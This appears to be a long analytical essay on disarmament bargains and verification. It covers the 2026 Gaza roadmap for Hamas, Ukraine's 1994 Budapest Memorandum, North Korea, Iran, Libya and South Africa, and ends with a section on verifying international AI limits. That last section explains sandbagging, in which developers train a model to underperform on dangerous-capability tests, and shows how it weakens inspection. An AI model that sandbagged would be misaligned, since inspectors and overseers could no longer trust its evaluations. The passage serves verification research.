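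Conclusions about a case also depend on which parts of it researchers study and when they stop. *Arms and Reconstruction in Post-Conflict Societies*, a 1997 review of five UN studies of disarmament, including those on Zimbabwe and Mozambique, criticized the studies for paying too little attention to what sustains peace after a settlement. Mozambique looked like a complete success in 1999, but Renamo had kept some armed men. Fighting broke out again in 2013, and Renamo's last base closed only in June 2023, almost thirty-one years after the peace agreement.

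## The Gaza disarmament plan of 2026

Unlike the peace processes in Angola and Mozambique, the plan to disarm Hamas in Gaza has no known outcome yet. Hamas accepted it in July 2026, Israel rejected it in August, and by early December nobody had reported a verified handover of weapons.

Hamas, the Islamist movement that has ruled Gaza since 2007, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. The Associated Press, citing Gaza's Health Ministry, reported that Israel's offensive had killed more than 73,000 Palestinians by the end of July 2026. The ministry's count does not separate civilians from fighters.

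The United States brokered a ceasefire in October 2025. In its first phase, Hamas exchanged its hostages for Palestinian prisoners, and Israel pulled back to a line that left it in control of 53 per cent of Gaza. In the second, Hamas was to disarm and Israel to withdraw further, but the agreement did not settle the order of these steps, according to the International Crisis Group's *Hollow Promises* (2026). A Board of Peace chaired by President Trump oversees the plan, with the endorsement of the UN Security Council. The board's representative for Gaza is Nickolay Mladenov, a Bulgarian diplomat.

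### What Hamas accepted

In March 2026 Mladenov proposed that Hamas surrender every weapon over 250 days, with no explicit link to Israeli withdrawals. Hamas and the other Palestinian factions held out for parallel steps. On 30 July they accepted a fifteen-point roadmap, which appears in full in The National's *Read Gaza Board of Peace's Hamas disarmament plan in full* (2026). It sets out this order:

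| Stage | Hamas and other armed groups | Israel | Committees and foreign troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before disarmament | Stop all military operations | Stops military operations and completes the rest of the first phase | Verifiers certify that both sides have done so |
| Change of government | Hand over police weapons and the running of Gaza | | A Palestinian committee takes over and a stabilization force deploys |
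| Heavy weapons, workshops, depots and tunnels | Give them up in stages | Withdraws in stages | The Palestinian committee stores the weapons and the verifiers monitor the process |
| Personal weapons | Register them under Palestinian law | | The Palestinian committee issues and revokes licences |

The Palestinian committee is the National Committee for the Administration of Gaza, made up of fourteen technocrats with no party ties. At the end of the process, it alone may hold, store or control weapons in Gaza, and nobody may transfer any to Israel or any other non-Palestinian party. *Gaza deal explained* (Eichner and Halabi, 2026) cites a source in the Board of Peace who said the committee would keep the weapons out of the armed groups' reach and put them out of service there.

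An International Verification Committee decides when the process can move from one stage to the next. Its members come from the four guarantors (the United States, Egypt, Qatar and Turkey), the Board of Peace and the stabilization force. Neither Israel nor Hamas has a seat. The United States is represented in all three groups, since it is a guarantor, Trump chairs the Board and an American general commands the force.

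The International Stabilization Force is meant to stand between Israeli troops and the areas the Palestinian committee runs, and to monitor whether all parties keep the ceasefire. It is not allowed to police Palestinians.

A Board official told the Associated Press on 30 July that removing the heavy weapons and tunnels could take 200 to 350 days, but that estimate is not in the agreement. The Media Line's *What President Trump's Gaza Deal Actually Says About Hamas' Weapons* points out that the agreement also does not specify where the storage sites would be, who would guard them, or what happens if the verifiers disagree or someone blocks an inspection. The agreement does not require an inventory either, so the verifiers would have no declared total to check against.

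The wording on rifles is also ambiguous. One point reserves all weapons for the committee, but the next lets the committee license personal weapons. Hamas could read this as allowing its members to keep registered rifles, while the Board could read it as forbidding them to.

### Who goes first

In a statement on 31 July, Hamas made the second phase depend on Israel completing the first. It also made giving up its heavy weapons conditional on an end to attacks, Israeli withdrawal, reconstruction and an independent Palestinian state, according to the text in Tehran Times' *No disarmament before Israeli Gaza pullout*. The roadmap promises only "appropriate conditions for a credible pathway" to statehood. Israel could reasonably worry that Hamas would always be able to cite an unmet condition.

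The first phase supports Hamas's fear of moving first. Hamas returned the hostages, which it could not undo. Israel withdrew to the agreed line but then advanced again, and by December it held two-thirds of Gaza, according to Infobae's *La fuerza internacional para Gaza desplegará hasta 500 soldados en el sur* (2026). More than 1,700 Palestinians had died since the ceasefire began. Many Palestinians also recall 1982, when an Israeli-backed militia massacred people in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps soon after the Palestine Liberation Organization's fighters left Beirut.

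Israel's fears are also based on experience. The attackers of October 2023 relied heavily on rifles, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu argued in February that the AK-47 was the heavy weapon that did the most damage. On this view, a plan that collected rockets but left the rifles would leave Hamas able to repeat the attack. Ghazi Hamad, one of the negotiators who accepted the roadmap, said in October 2023 that Hamas would repeat it "again and again". Israeli security officials told lawmakers in autumn 2025 that they assumed Hamas would keep its weapons whatever it had agreed to, according to Ynet's *Hamas will not disarm despite Gaza agreement, say Israeli officials*.

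Storage inside Gaza makes this worse for Israel, because Hamas might seize the weapons back from a committee that has no army. Shortly before the July announcement, an Israeli political source told the news agency AFP that Israel wanted the weapons taken out of Gaza, according to Kauno diena's *„Hamas“ sudarė susitarimą dėl nusiginklavimo ir Izraelio pajėgų išvedimo iš Gazos Ruožo*. Hamas would see the removal of its arsenal as surrender and would lose any chance of recovering the weapons if Israel attacked.

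If Hamas disarmed first, it would give up nearly all it has left to trade. Its weapons make the third of Gaza that Israel does not hold hard to occupy, though they did not keep the Israeli army out of the rest. They also protect Hamas members from rival groups, some of which Israel has armed. Once the committee had disabled the weapons and filled in the tunnels, Hamas would need years and much secrecy to replace them, while Israel could stay where it was.

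If Israel withdrew first, it would lose a buffer and its main means of pressure. It could send its army back in, so withdrawal is easier to reverse than disarmament. But soldiers would die if the army returned, and it might have to fight around foreign peacekeepers. Israelis also remember that 1,200 people died before their army regained control in 2023.

Under the roadmap, Israel would withdraw as Hamas disarms. But Israel would first have to stop its military operations, before Hamas hands over any heavy weapons. *Assessing the Roadmap for Gaza* (2026), from JINSA, a pro-Israel research institute in Washington, lists Israel's freedom to respond to threats from Hamas among the main unresolved issues, along with withdrawal and permanent disarmament.

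Fear may not fully explain either side's position. On 2 August the Israeli energy minister, Eli Cohen, backed a full military takeover of Gaza. Hamas regards armed resistance as part of its identity, and the Crisis Group thinks Hamas might try to keep some tunnels. If the Israeli government wants the land, or Hamas wants to keep its weapons, that side would object to any order of steps.

### Guarantors without a signature from Israel

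A person with knowledge of the matter told the Associated Press that Israel was fully involved in the talks but did not sign the deal, which is between Hamas and the countries mediating and guaranteeing it. In response to Israeli doubts, an American official said the roadmap required nothing of Israel beyond what it had accepted in the original ceasefire plan. That is a fair point about ending attacks and eventually withdrawing, but the original plan left open the order of the steps, which is what the two sides disagree about.

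The roadmap gives the guarantors seats on the verification committee, but it specifies no penalties for either side and obliges nobody to impose any. Hamas had spent months seeking assurances, mainly from Washington, that someone would hold Israel to the terms if Hamas agreed to disarm. The Crisis Group infers from Hamas's acceptance that the Board offered such assurances in July, but no published text contains them.

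On 31 July Mladenov wrote that withdrawal "must move in lockstep with decommissioning". On 3 August, after Mladenov had met Netanyahu, the Board announced that Israel would withdraw only once decommissioning was complete, and that decommissioning covered light weapons as well as heavy ones and tunnels. The Board, which was responsible for setting up the verification committee, was therefore endorsing a different sequence from the one Hamas had agreed to four days earlier.

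Walter's conditions for a credible guarantor include the ability and will to punish both sides, which is the hardest to meet in Gaza. Egypt, Qatar and Turkey have channels to Hamas but little power over Israel. The United States can pressure both sides because it arms Israel and can encourage or restrain an Israeli offensive. In August, however, it threatened only Hamas. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said on the 17th that the United States would support Israel in "finishing the job" if Hamas did not start surrendering weapons and tunnels within 60 to 90 days, but he set no deadline for Israel.

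When that period ended, between mid-October and mid-November, Hamas had not started disarming and Israel had not returned to full-scale war. Hamas could take this as a sign that American threats are empty, but the delay was not its fault alone, because the committee that was supposed to receive its weapons was still outside Gaza.

Pressure on Israel came later. Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* reports that Mladenov wrote to Netanyahu on 24 November, warning that the Board would hand back its mandate if Israel did not meet its ceasefire commitments. Five days later Israel's security cabinet approved a first deployment of the stabilization force. Washington can evidently get Israel to give way on some points, but the cabinet did not accept the roadmap or agree to withdraw.

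### The position in early December

Netanyahu had told his cabinet on 9 August that Israel rejected the roadmap. A July decision to admit about 200 foreign troops lapsed when he froze it under pressure from far-right ministers. His bloc lost its majority in the election of 27 October, and he approved the new deployment on 29 November as a caretaker while the parties negotiated a coalition. A new government might keep his policy, since opposition politicians have also insisted that Hamas give up every weapon.

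The force's commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, said on 3 December that up to 500 personnel would enter Rafah, a largely destroyed city under Israeli control, within 60 days. Israel's Foreign Ministry says their only mission is to disarm Hamas. The UN mandate is broader and also includes securing borders, protecting aid and training police, according to Cornwell's Reuters report, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (2026). The first contingent would be at most 2.5 per cent of the 20,000 troops Jeffers was aiming for in February.

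The contingent is also in the wrong place to protect anyone who disarms. Rafah lies behind Israeli lines, and Jeffers expects his troops to have little contact with Gaza's two million people. The British-led troops in Zimbabwe were also few, but they lived beside the guerrillas. Jeffers promised that the force would not hinder Israel's response to imminent threats, according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*. The version that Israel approved leaves out monitoring of the Israeli army, according to Fakti.bg's *International forces must enter Gaza within 60 days*.

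Under the roadmap, the Palestinian committee and a new Palestinian police force would do most of the work of collecting weapons. Berman reports in *Chief of international Gaza force says 500 troops to deploy to Rafah* that Israel has not let the committee into Gaza, and that thousands of police recruits still need Israeli permission to leave for several months of training in Egypt. Israel has admitted a force to disarm Hamas, but Hamas agreed to give its weapons to the committee.

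Mladenov told the Security Council on 30 November that the deal "still needs to be tested in reality". Officials had chosen sites for collecting and destroying weapons, he said, but Israel had only partly met its commitments, including the one to end military operations, and Hamas had not stopped all its militant activity, according to Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*. Three days later, Jeffers answered "First things first" to reporters who asked when Hamas would begin handing over weapons.

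### What the stalled plan can tell us

A lack of trust held up disarmament in Gaza before verification began. Inspectors have not yet had any depots or tunnels to inspect, so the case provides no evidence on whether the verification committee could find hidden weapons. Better inspections might ease Israel's fear of cheating, but they would not settle who moves first or who would stop Israel from attacking afterwards.

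The roadmap's design contributed to the delay. The verifiers must certify each stage before the next begins, which protects both sides from going too far alone but lets one missing approval stop the whole process. The timetable was due within fourteen days of "all parties" approving the roadmap, and Israel never approved it. A smaller opening exchange, such as one depot for one strip of territory, would have needed less trust, but in August Israel was refusing any withdrawal before complete disarmament, which ruled out even that.

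Hamas's signature is weak evidence that it will disarm. A member of its political bureau told the Crisis Group in August that Hamas had doubted Netanyahu would agree and had wanted to "throw the ball onto Israel's court". Promising to disarm carries little risk when the other side will probably refuse the terms, so Hamas might have signed just as readily if it meant to keep its weapons. Israel's refusal is equally hard to interpret, since its government would have refused whether it feared another attack or wanted to keep the territory.

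Either side could learn more about the other by taking a step whose risk it can bear. If Israel stopped its strikes and let the committee in, Hamas would have to hand over its police weapons or openly break its word. If Hamas gave up a first rocket depot to the committee, Israel would have to decide whether to pull back in return. Mladenov made the first point to the Security Council when he said that continued strikes were delaying any test of Hamas's promises.

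## Case studies of states that gave up or limited weapons programmes

Under the Gaza roadmap, Hamas would give up nearly everything it could fight with. A state that gives up a weapons programme usually keeps its army, its police and a border that other governments recognize, so its leaders have less reason to fear an immediate massacre. The more likely danger is that the other side may take their concessions and then stop delivering what it promised, or attack years later when the balance of power favours it.

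### What Ukraine had to give up

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), written by one of the American negotiators, lists 44 bombers, 176 long-range missiles able to carry 1,240 warheads, and about 1,900 strategic warheads in all. About 2,500 smaller, tactical warheads had gone back to Russia by May 1992.

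The two governments said that launching the missiles required orders from both the Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president. But Ukrainian troops had physical custody of the warheads. American officials assumed that Russians guarded the storage bunkers until they learned otherwise in autumn 1993. The Russians had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

Soon after independence, officers of the missile force told Ukrainian officials that to keep some of the nuclear weapons, Ukraine would need its own launch system and a supply of tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. Ukraine had no test site, and the warheads would last only 10 to 15 years. The officials concluded that Ukraine could not afford this. They did not publicise the review, perhaps because doing so would have weakened their position in negotiations.

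In *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, written for Stanford's CISAC, Pifer also argues that a Russian first strike could have destroyed most of the nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Russia, by contrast, would have survived a Ukrainian strike with enough weapons to devastate Ukraine, so on this view Ukraine had no usable deterrent.

Soldatenko (2025), in *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum*, argues that Ukraine's lack of launch control mattered little in the long run, because the country had uranium, skilled engineers and missile factories. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, which is otherwise sceptical of a nuclear Ukraine, agrees that the country could have developed the missing parts fairly quickly. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* draws on archives to dispute the claim that Ukraine could not have operated the weapons.

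Both sides may be right. Ukraine had no deterrent ready in 1994 but could probably have built one. During that time, Russia would have had a strong reason to attack, as in Fearon's account of preventive war, and Western governments would have withheld the loans and aid that Ukraine badly needed. Keeping the weapons would therefore also have left Ukraine vulnerable for a time, and nobody can know whether it would have survived.

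### Warheads for fuel

Ukraine and Russia could divide the transfer of tactical warheads to Russia into small shipments, and that part of their bargain went well. In March 1992 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, halted the shipments because he had no proof that Russia was dismantling the warheads. Shipments resumed within about a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling.

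The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a Trilateral Statement in January 1994. Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months. In return, Russia would send Ukraine fuel rods containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium for its power stations. The Russian nuclear ministry didn't have enough cash to make the rods, so the United States advanced it $60 million. Ukrainian and Russian officials then agreed monthly schedules for both sets of shipments.

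Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads to Russia in March 1994. It complained that Russia was slow to send reactor fuel in return, but the fuel was arriving by April. If either side had stopped, the other would have lost only a small part of what it was owed. By 1 June 1996 all the warheads had left Ukraine, and Russia had also agreed to write off some of Ukraine's energy debt.

### Assurances and guarantees

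Ukraine could not receive protection for its borders in monthly instalments. It had to rely on the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, Britain and the United States in December 1994. In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), the other three countries made these promises:

- They would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders.
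- They would not use force or economic coercion against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows in the case of force.
- They would not use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state.
- They would seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons.
- They would consult if a question arose about these commitments.

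In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances as it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. None of the three promised to send troops. Russia was also the likeliest attacker, and it could veto any action by the UN Security Council.

American negotiators insisted on calling these promises *assurances*. At a Brookings event, Pifer explained that Americans understand a *guarantee* as a commitment of military force, such as NATO members have (Brookings 2014). Hoffman, in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, distinguishes an assurance, in which a state says what it will not do, from a guarantee, in which it says what it will do. By that test, none of the three countries guaranteed Ukraine's borders.

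The English text of the Budapest Memorandum offers Ukraine "assurances", but the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian texts use words that mean "guarantees", a stronger commitment. In January 1994, American officials had read a statement into the negotiating record that these words meant "assurances" in the earlier Trilateral Statement, and the Russian and Ukrainian delegations had agreed. Ukrainian diplomats therefore knew that the commitment was the weaker one, though Ukrainians who read only the published text might have expected more.

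The Razumkov Centre's *Ukraine's Security Guarantees* distinguishes guarantees from assurances by their legal force, since states normally put guarantees in binding treaties. Soldatenko argues that the negotiators deliberately left it unclear whether the Budapest Memorandum was binding. That ambiguity helped Ukraine's parliament to accept the deal, but it probably made little difference to Ukraine's safety, because even a binding promise not to attack does not oblige anyone to fight the attacker.

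### What followed in 2014 and 2022

The promise to consult was useful at first. In 2003 Ukraine and Russia settled a dispute over Tuzla Island, in the waters between them, with help from American diplomats. But when Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, it refused to attend consultations and vetoed the Security Council resolution against the annexation. It then backed separatists in eastern Ukraine and launched a full invasion in February 2022.

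In the 1990s, American officials told the Ukrainians that the United States would respond to a violation, but not by sending troops. They did not discuss what the response would be. In the three years before December 2024, the United States gave Ukraine well over $100 billion in military and financial aid. Aid on that scale might have helped to deter Russia, but only if Russia had expected it. The United States left both parts of the earlier formula for guarantors, the size of the penalty and its likelihood, vague until after the attack.

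Ukraine still had an army after giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and in 2022 that army, with Western weapons, kept Russian forces out of Kyiv. A guerrilla group that had disarmed would have had no other forces to defend it.

Pifer thinks the talks would have stalled if Ukraine had held out for a true guarantee, because the United States would not give one and the Senate would probably have rejected it anyway. Hoffman wants the United States to stop offering assurances and to conclude future disarmament deals only with commitments as strong as those in Article 5 of the NATO treaty, though he admits that the Senate would be a severe obstacle. In practice, his rule might do more to reduce the number of deals than to make them safer.

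Hoffman also cites Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave up Soviet weapons for the same assurances. He counts both as failures, because Belarus now hosts Russian nuclear weapons and Kazakhstan's safety depends on Russian restraint. Both are weaker evidence than Ukraine, since Belarus's government chose to host the weapons and nobody has invaded Kazakhstan.

About 30 per cent of Ukrainians wanted to keep nuclear weapons in 1994, while 73 per cent wanted to restore them in December 2024. Ukraine is again negotiating over security guarantees. American negotiators are offering guarantees modelled on Article 5 but have privately ruled out troops or bases in Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). Such guarantees would lack the visible resolve that Walter requires of a guarantor. President Trump said in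 November that he did not want to discuss guarantees until there was a deal. Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026) argues against this order because Ukraine would have to settle its borders before learning who would protect them.

### North Korea: a freeze that both sides could end

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States and North Korea tried to match each concession by one side with a concession by the other. North Korea had a small reactor and a plutonium extraction plant at Yongbyon, two larger reactors under construction, and about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The United States would organize a consortium to replace the reactors with two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons.

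| Stage | North Korea | United States and partners | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Freezes its plants and building work; stores the fuel rods under inspection | Supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and start the new reactors | Neither side very much, since both could stop |
| First new reactor largely built | Accounts for all the plutonium it has made | Hold back the key nuclear parts until it does | North Korea, which reveals its past before it has a working reactor |
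| First new reactor finished | Sends the fuel rods abroad and starts dismantling its old plants | Deliver the nuclear parts | North Korea loses its quickest route to a bomb, and its partners lose their main source of pressure |
| Second new reactor finished | Completes the dismantling | Finish the project | North Korea, if it still needs foreign fuel and parts |

The United States and North Korea never got past the first stage of their 1994 Agreed Framework. The consortium building the reactors for North Korea aimed to finish them in 2003 but did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Fuel oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The United States had promised to start easing trade restrictions within three months but did not lift most of them until 2000.

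North Korea caused delays too. It spent months objecting to a South Korean reactor design. One of its submarines ran aground while landing agents in South Korea in 1996, and in 1998 it fired a rocket over Japan. Both incidents interrupted work with South Korea and Japan, which were paying for most of the project. North Korea also refused to let inspectors investigate how much plutonium it had made before 1994. The framework allowed it to postpone that investigation, but inspectors expected the investigation to take three or four years, so postponing it made further delay certain.

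In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. They reported that North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the inspectors' seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The small reactor was running again by the end of February. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

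Inspectors had verified the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years, but they could not monitor enrichment work elsewhere. American critics concluded that North Korea had never intended to disarm. Defenders of the agreement answer that North Korea may have been hedging against a partner that was years behind on its own promises. Enrichment fits both explanations, since a government would want a second route to a bomb whether it planned to cheat or expected the promised reactors never to arrive.

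The freeze still limited North Korea's weapons programme, because the two larger reactors, which might have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, decayed beyond use. North Korea could also risk letting the agreement fail. The United States had considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery within range of Seoul threatened to make any war extremely destructive, and that artillery was still there in 2003.

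### Iran: limits for relief

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted much tighter limits than North Korea had, though most were temporary. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000 for ten years. It agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years, shipped most of its stock to Russia, and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The time it would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

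Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme first. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed this in January 2016, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted or suspended many of their sanctions, with more relief due in 2023. Other parties could bring UN sanctions back quickly if Iran broke the deal. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, praise this "snapback" as a way to punish a violation without abandoning the agreement. But snapback could be used only against Iran. If the United States broke its word, Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying itself.

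The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that Iran was complying at the time. American opponents of the deal objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. Those objections concerned the deal's terms, not Iran's compliance. European governments stayed in, but they could not deliver the trade Iran had expected because their companies would not risk American penalties.

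Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them one at a time. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons, and cut back inspectors' access. This retaliation did not win back the sanctions relief and gave Iran's enemies more to fear. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August, and UN sanctions returned in late September.

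After the bombing, inspectors could visit most of Iran's undamaged sites but none of the damaged ones. The IAEA could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency last estimated that Iran had 972 pounds (441 kilograms) of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs. Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after threats and acts of aggression.

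That argument suited Iran, since uncertainty about the uranium was one of its few remaining bargaining advantages, but it also had some substance. Iran had accepted limits and lost the reward for doing so, and its enemies had then bombed sites that it had opened to inspectors. Iranian leaders could conclude that access had failed to protect them, whether or not inspectors had supplied the targets. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked again.

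### Iran since the 2026 war

A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach a final agreement. *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (Hussain, 2026) cites analysts who saw the memorandum as a return to trading nuclear limits for sanctions relief. Iran would dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would ease sanctions on Iranian oil.

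The two sides immediately disagreed about inspections. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency would have to inspect the uranium sites to supervise the work. An Iranian deputy foreign minister replied that Iran would discuss access only as part of a final agreement, and after practical steps to end all sanctions, according to Mint's *IAEA chief says Iran's nuclear sites will be inspected, Tehran bars access*. Iran's opponents wanted access before they granted full relief, so a lack of trust held up progress.

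The memorandum collapsed over shipping before the United States and Iran could find out whether they could get past this obstacle. The United States bombed Iran on 7 and 8 July, citing Iranian attacks on commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran struck American bases in the region, and Trump declared the memorandum over. American forces then attacked on 13 consecutive nights, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026). The deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August.

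In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council. Iran's parliament then took up a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Al-Sharif reports in *Trump's 'no war, no peace' strategy on Iran has run its course*. Iran's top security official says the enriched uranium will stay in the country. Iran has still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*.

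By early December there were no serious talks. Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade first, while American officials refuse to make concessions just to start negotiations, according to Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران*. Эксперт's *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США* reports that Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer sought any peace deal. Four days later Iran's foreign minister said that talks were possible if Washington was serious, and that they could be based on the June memorandum, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

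### Libya: two readings

In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Within weeks American aircraft flew out centrifuge parts and bomb designs. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, and the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him that October.

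During the 2011 bombing of Libya, North Korea's government said that disarmament had left Libya open to attack. Hoffman includes Libya in a pattern of states that disarmed and then suffered invasion, regime change or insecurity. Western governments would surely have hesitated to bomb a country that might have retaliated with a nuclear weapon.

The other reading is that Libya had no such weapon to give up. Much of its equipment was still in crates, and it lacked the expertise to build a bomb soon. Gaddafi fell because many Libyans rebelled and outsiders helped them. Nobody had promised in 2003 to protect him from a revolt, and the sanctions relief he had bargained for lasted more than six years.

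The second reading explains Gaddafi's fall better, though nobody knows how far Libya would have got with eight more years of work. The first may influence other governments more, because a leader deciding whether to disarm will notice that the countries that welcomed Gaddafi back later helped to overthrow him, whatever their reasons.

### South Africa: willing first, verified later

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and had started on a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office in 1989, and technicians had taken the bombs apart by the middle of 1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July. De Klerk did not publicly disclose the bombs until March 1993.

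South Africa's disarmament did not depend on a rival doing the same, so no one could break a promise to reciprocate. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had become an obstacle to normal relations with other countries. Some observers also suspect that the white government did not want to leave them to a black majority government. Whatever its motives, the government decided to disarm before outside verification was possible.

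Proving that South Africa had disarmed was harder than disarming, because technicians had destroyed the bomb designs and many other records before inspectors knew about the weapons programme. The IAEA had to compare years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained. It also interviewed staff and visited former weapons sites, and it found no sign that any material was missing. South Africa's openness helped by letting inspectors follow up whatever puzzled them.

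A state facing a hostile neighbour could not easily copy this. If it disarmed in secret, it would become vulnerable without getting anything in return, and its neighbour might still suspect it of hiding a bomb. But the case shows that weak evidence need not prevent disarmament when the disarming state has little to fear.

### Reversibility, breakout and reward

| | How reversible the step was | Time to break out afterwards | Whether others could withdraw the reward |
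|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Hardly: Russia dismantled the warheads | Probably years | Not the fuel already delivered, but Russia could stop respecting the border at any time |
| North Korea | Almost fully | Weeks to restart the reactor, months to extract plutonium | Yes: the oil stopped and the reactors were never finished |
| Iran, 2015 deal | Partly: it kept centrifuges and expertise | About a year for one bomb's material | Yes: American sanctions returned within months |
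| Libya | Hardly: the equipment left the country | Many years | Yes, though the relief lasted until the uprising; protection was never part of the deal |
| South Africa | Partly: it kept the uranium, under inspection | Uncertain, but shorter than starting again | There was no agreed reward |

Hoffman's pattern, in which states that keep nuclear weapons survive and states that disarm suffer, leaves out South Africa. It is also weak evidence of what would have happened to the others if they had refused. Still, none of the four states that bargained received a lasting reward that protected it.

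A disarming state is safest with a reward it receives in full, such as fuel or cancelled debt. But the other side can't withhold a reward it has already delivered, so governments that fear cheating prefer rewards they can stop. Ukraine's exchange avoided this problem because Russia compensated it for the warheads batch by batch, and no single batch was worth much.

A state that keeps the ability to rearm can respond to a broken promise, but rearming may be dangerous. As Iran rebuilt its stock of enriched uranium, it came close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but had no bomb to deter them. Ukraine would have faced the same danger if it had tried to take control of its arsenal in the 1990s. When North Korea went through this stage, it already had artillery aimed at Seoul that could deter an attack.

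## Verifying limits on AI: proposals and technical tests

Inspectors in North Korea could check the plutonium freeze by putting seals and cameras on a reactor, but there is less to seal in an AI programme. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips, which produces a file of numbers called *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and inspectors cannot show that a government has deleted every copy of the weights.

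Most proposals therefore concentrate on *compute*, the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI models. The most advanced models need thousands of expensive chips, which in turn need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could look at several things, each of which leaves something out:

| What inspectors look at | What they can learn | What they can miss |
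|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a country has | Hidden or smuggled chips, and powerful consumer graphics cards |
| Data centres and their power supply | Where large-scale computing takes place | What the chips are computing |
| Records of training runs | How large a run was, and what code and data went into it | Runs that nobody recorded |
| Tests of a finished model | Abilities that the testers manage to bring out | Abilities that they fail to bring out |

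A test for dangerous capabilities might ask whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A model that succeeds has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the developer may have trained it to underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the tests detect it nine times in ten when it exists. A clean result should lower the inspector's estimate to about 9 per cent. If sandbagging cuts the detection rate to 50 per cent, a clean result should lower the estimate only to about 33 per cent.

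Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that inspectors must confirm they are testing the model the developer actually uses. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in this respect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements, which outside experts can check against objective standards.

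### Limits on compute go out of date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to postpone AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². But training methods keep improving. The paper uses an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations could produce a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ at the start.

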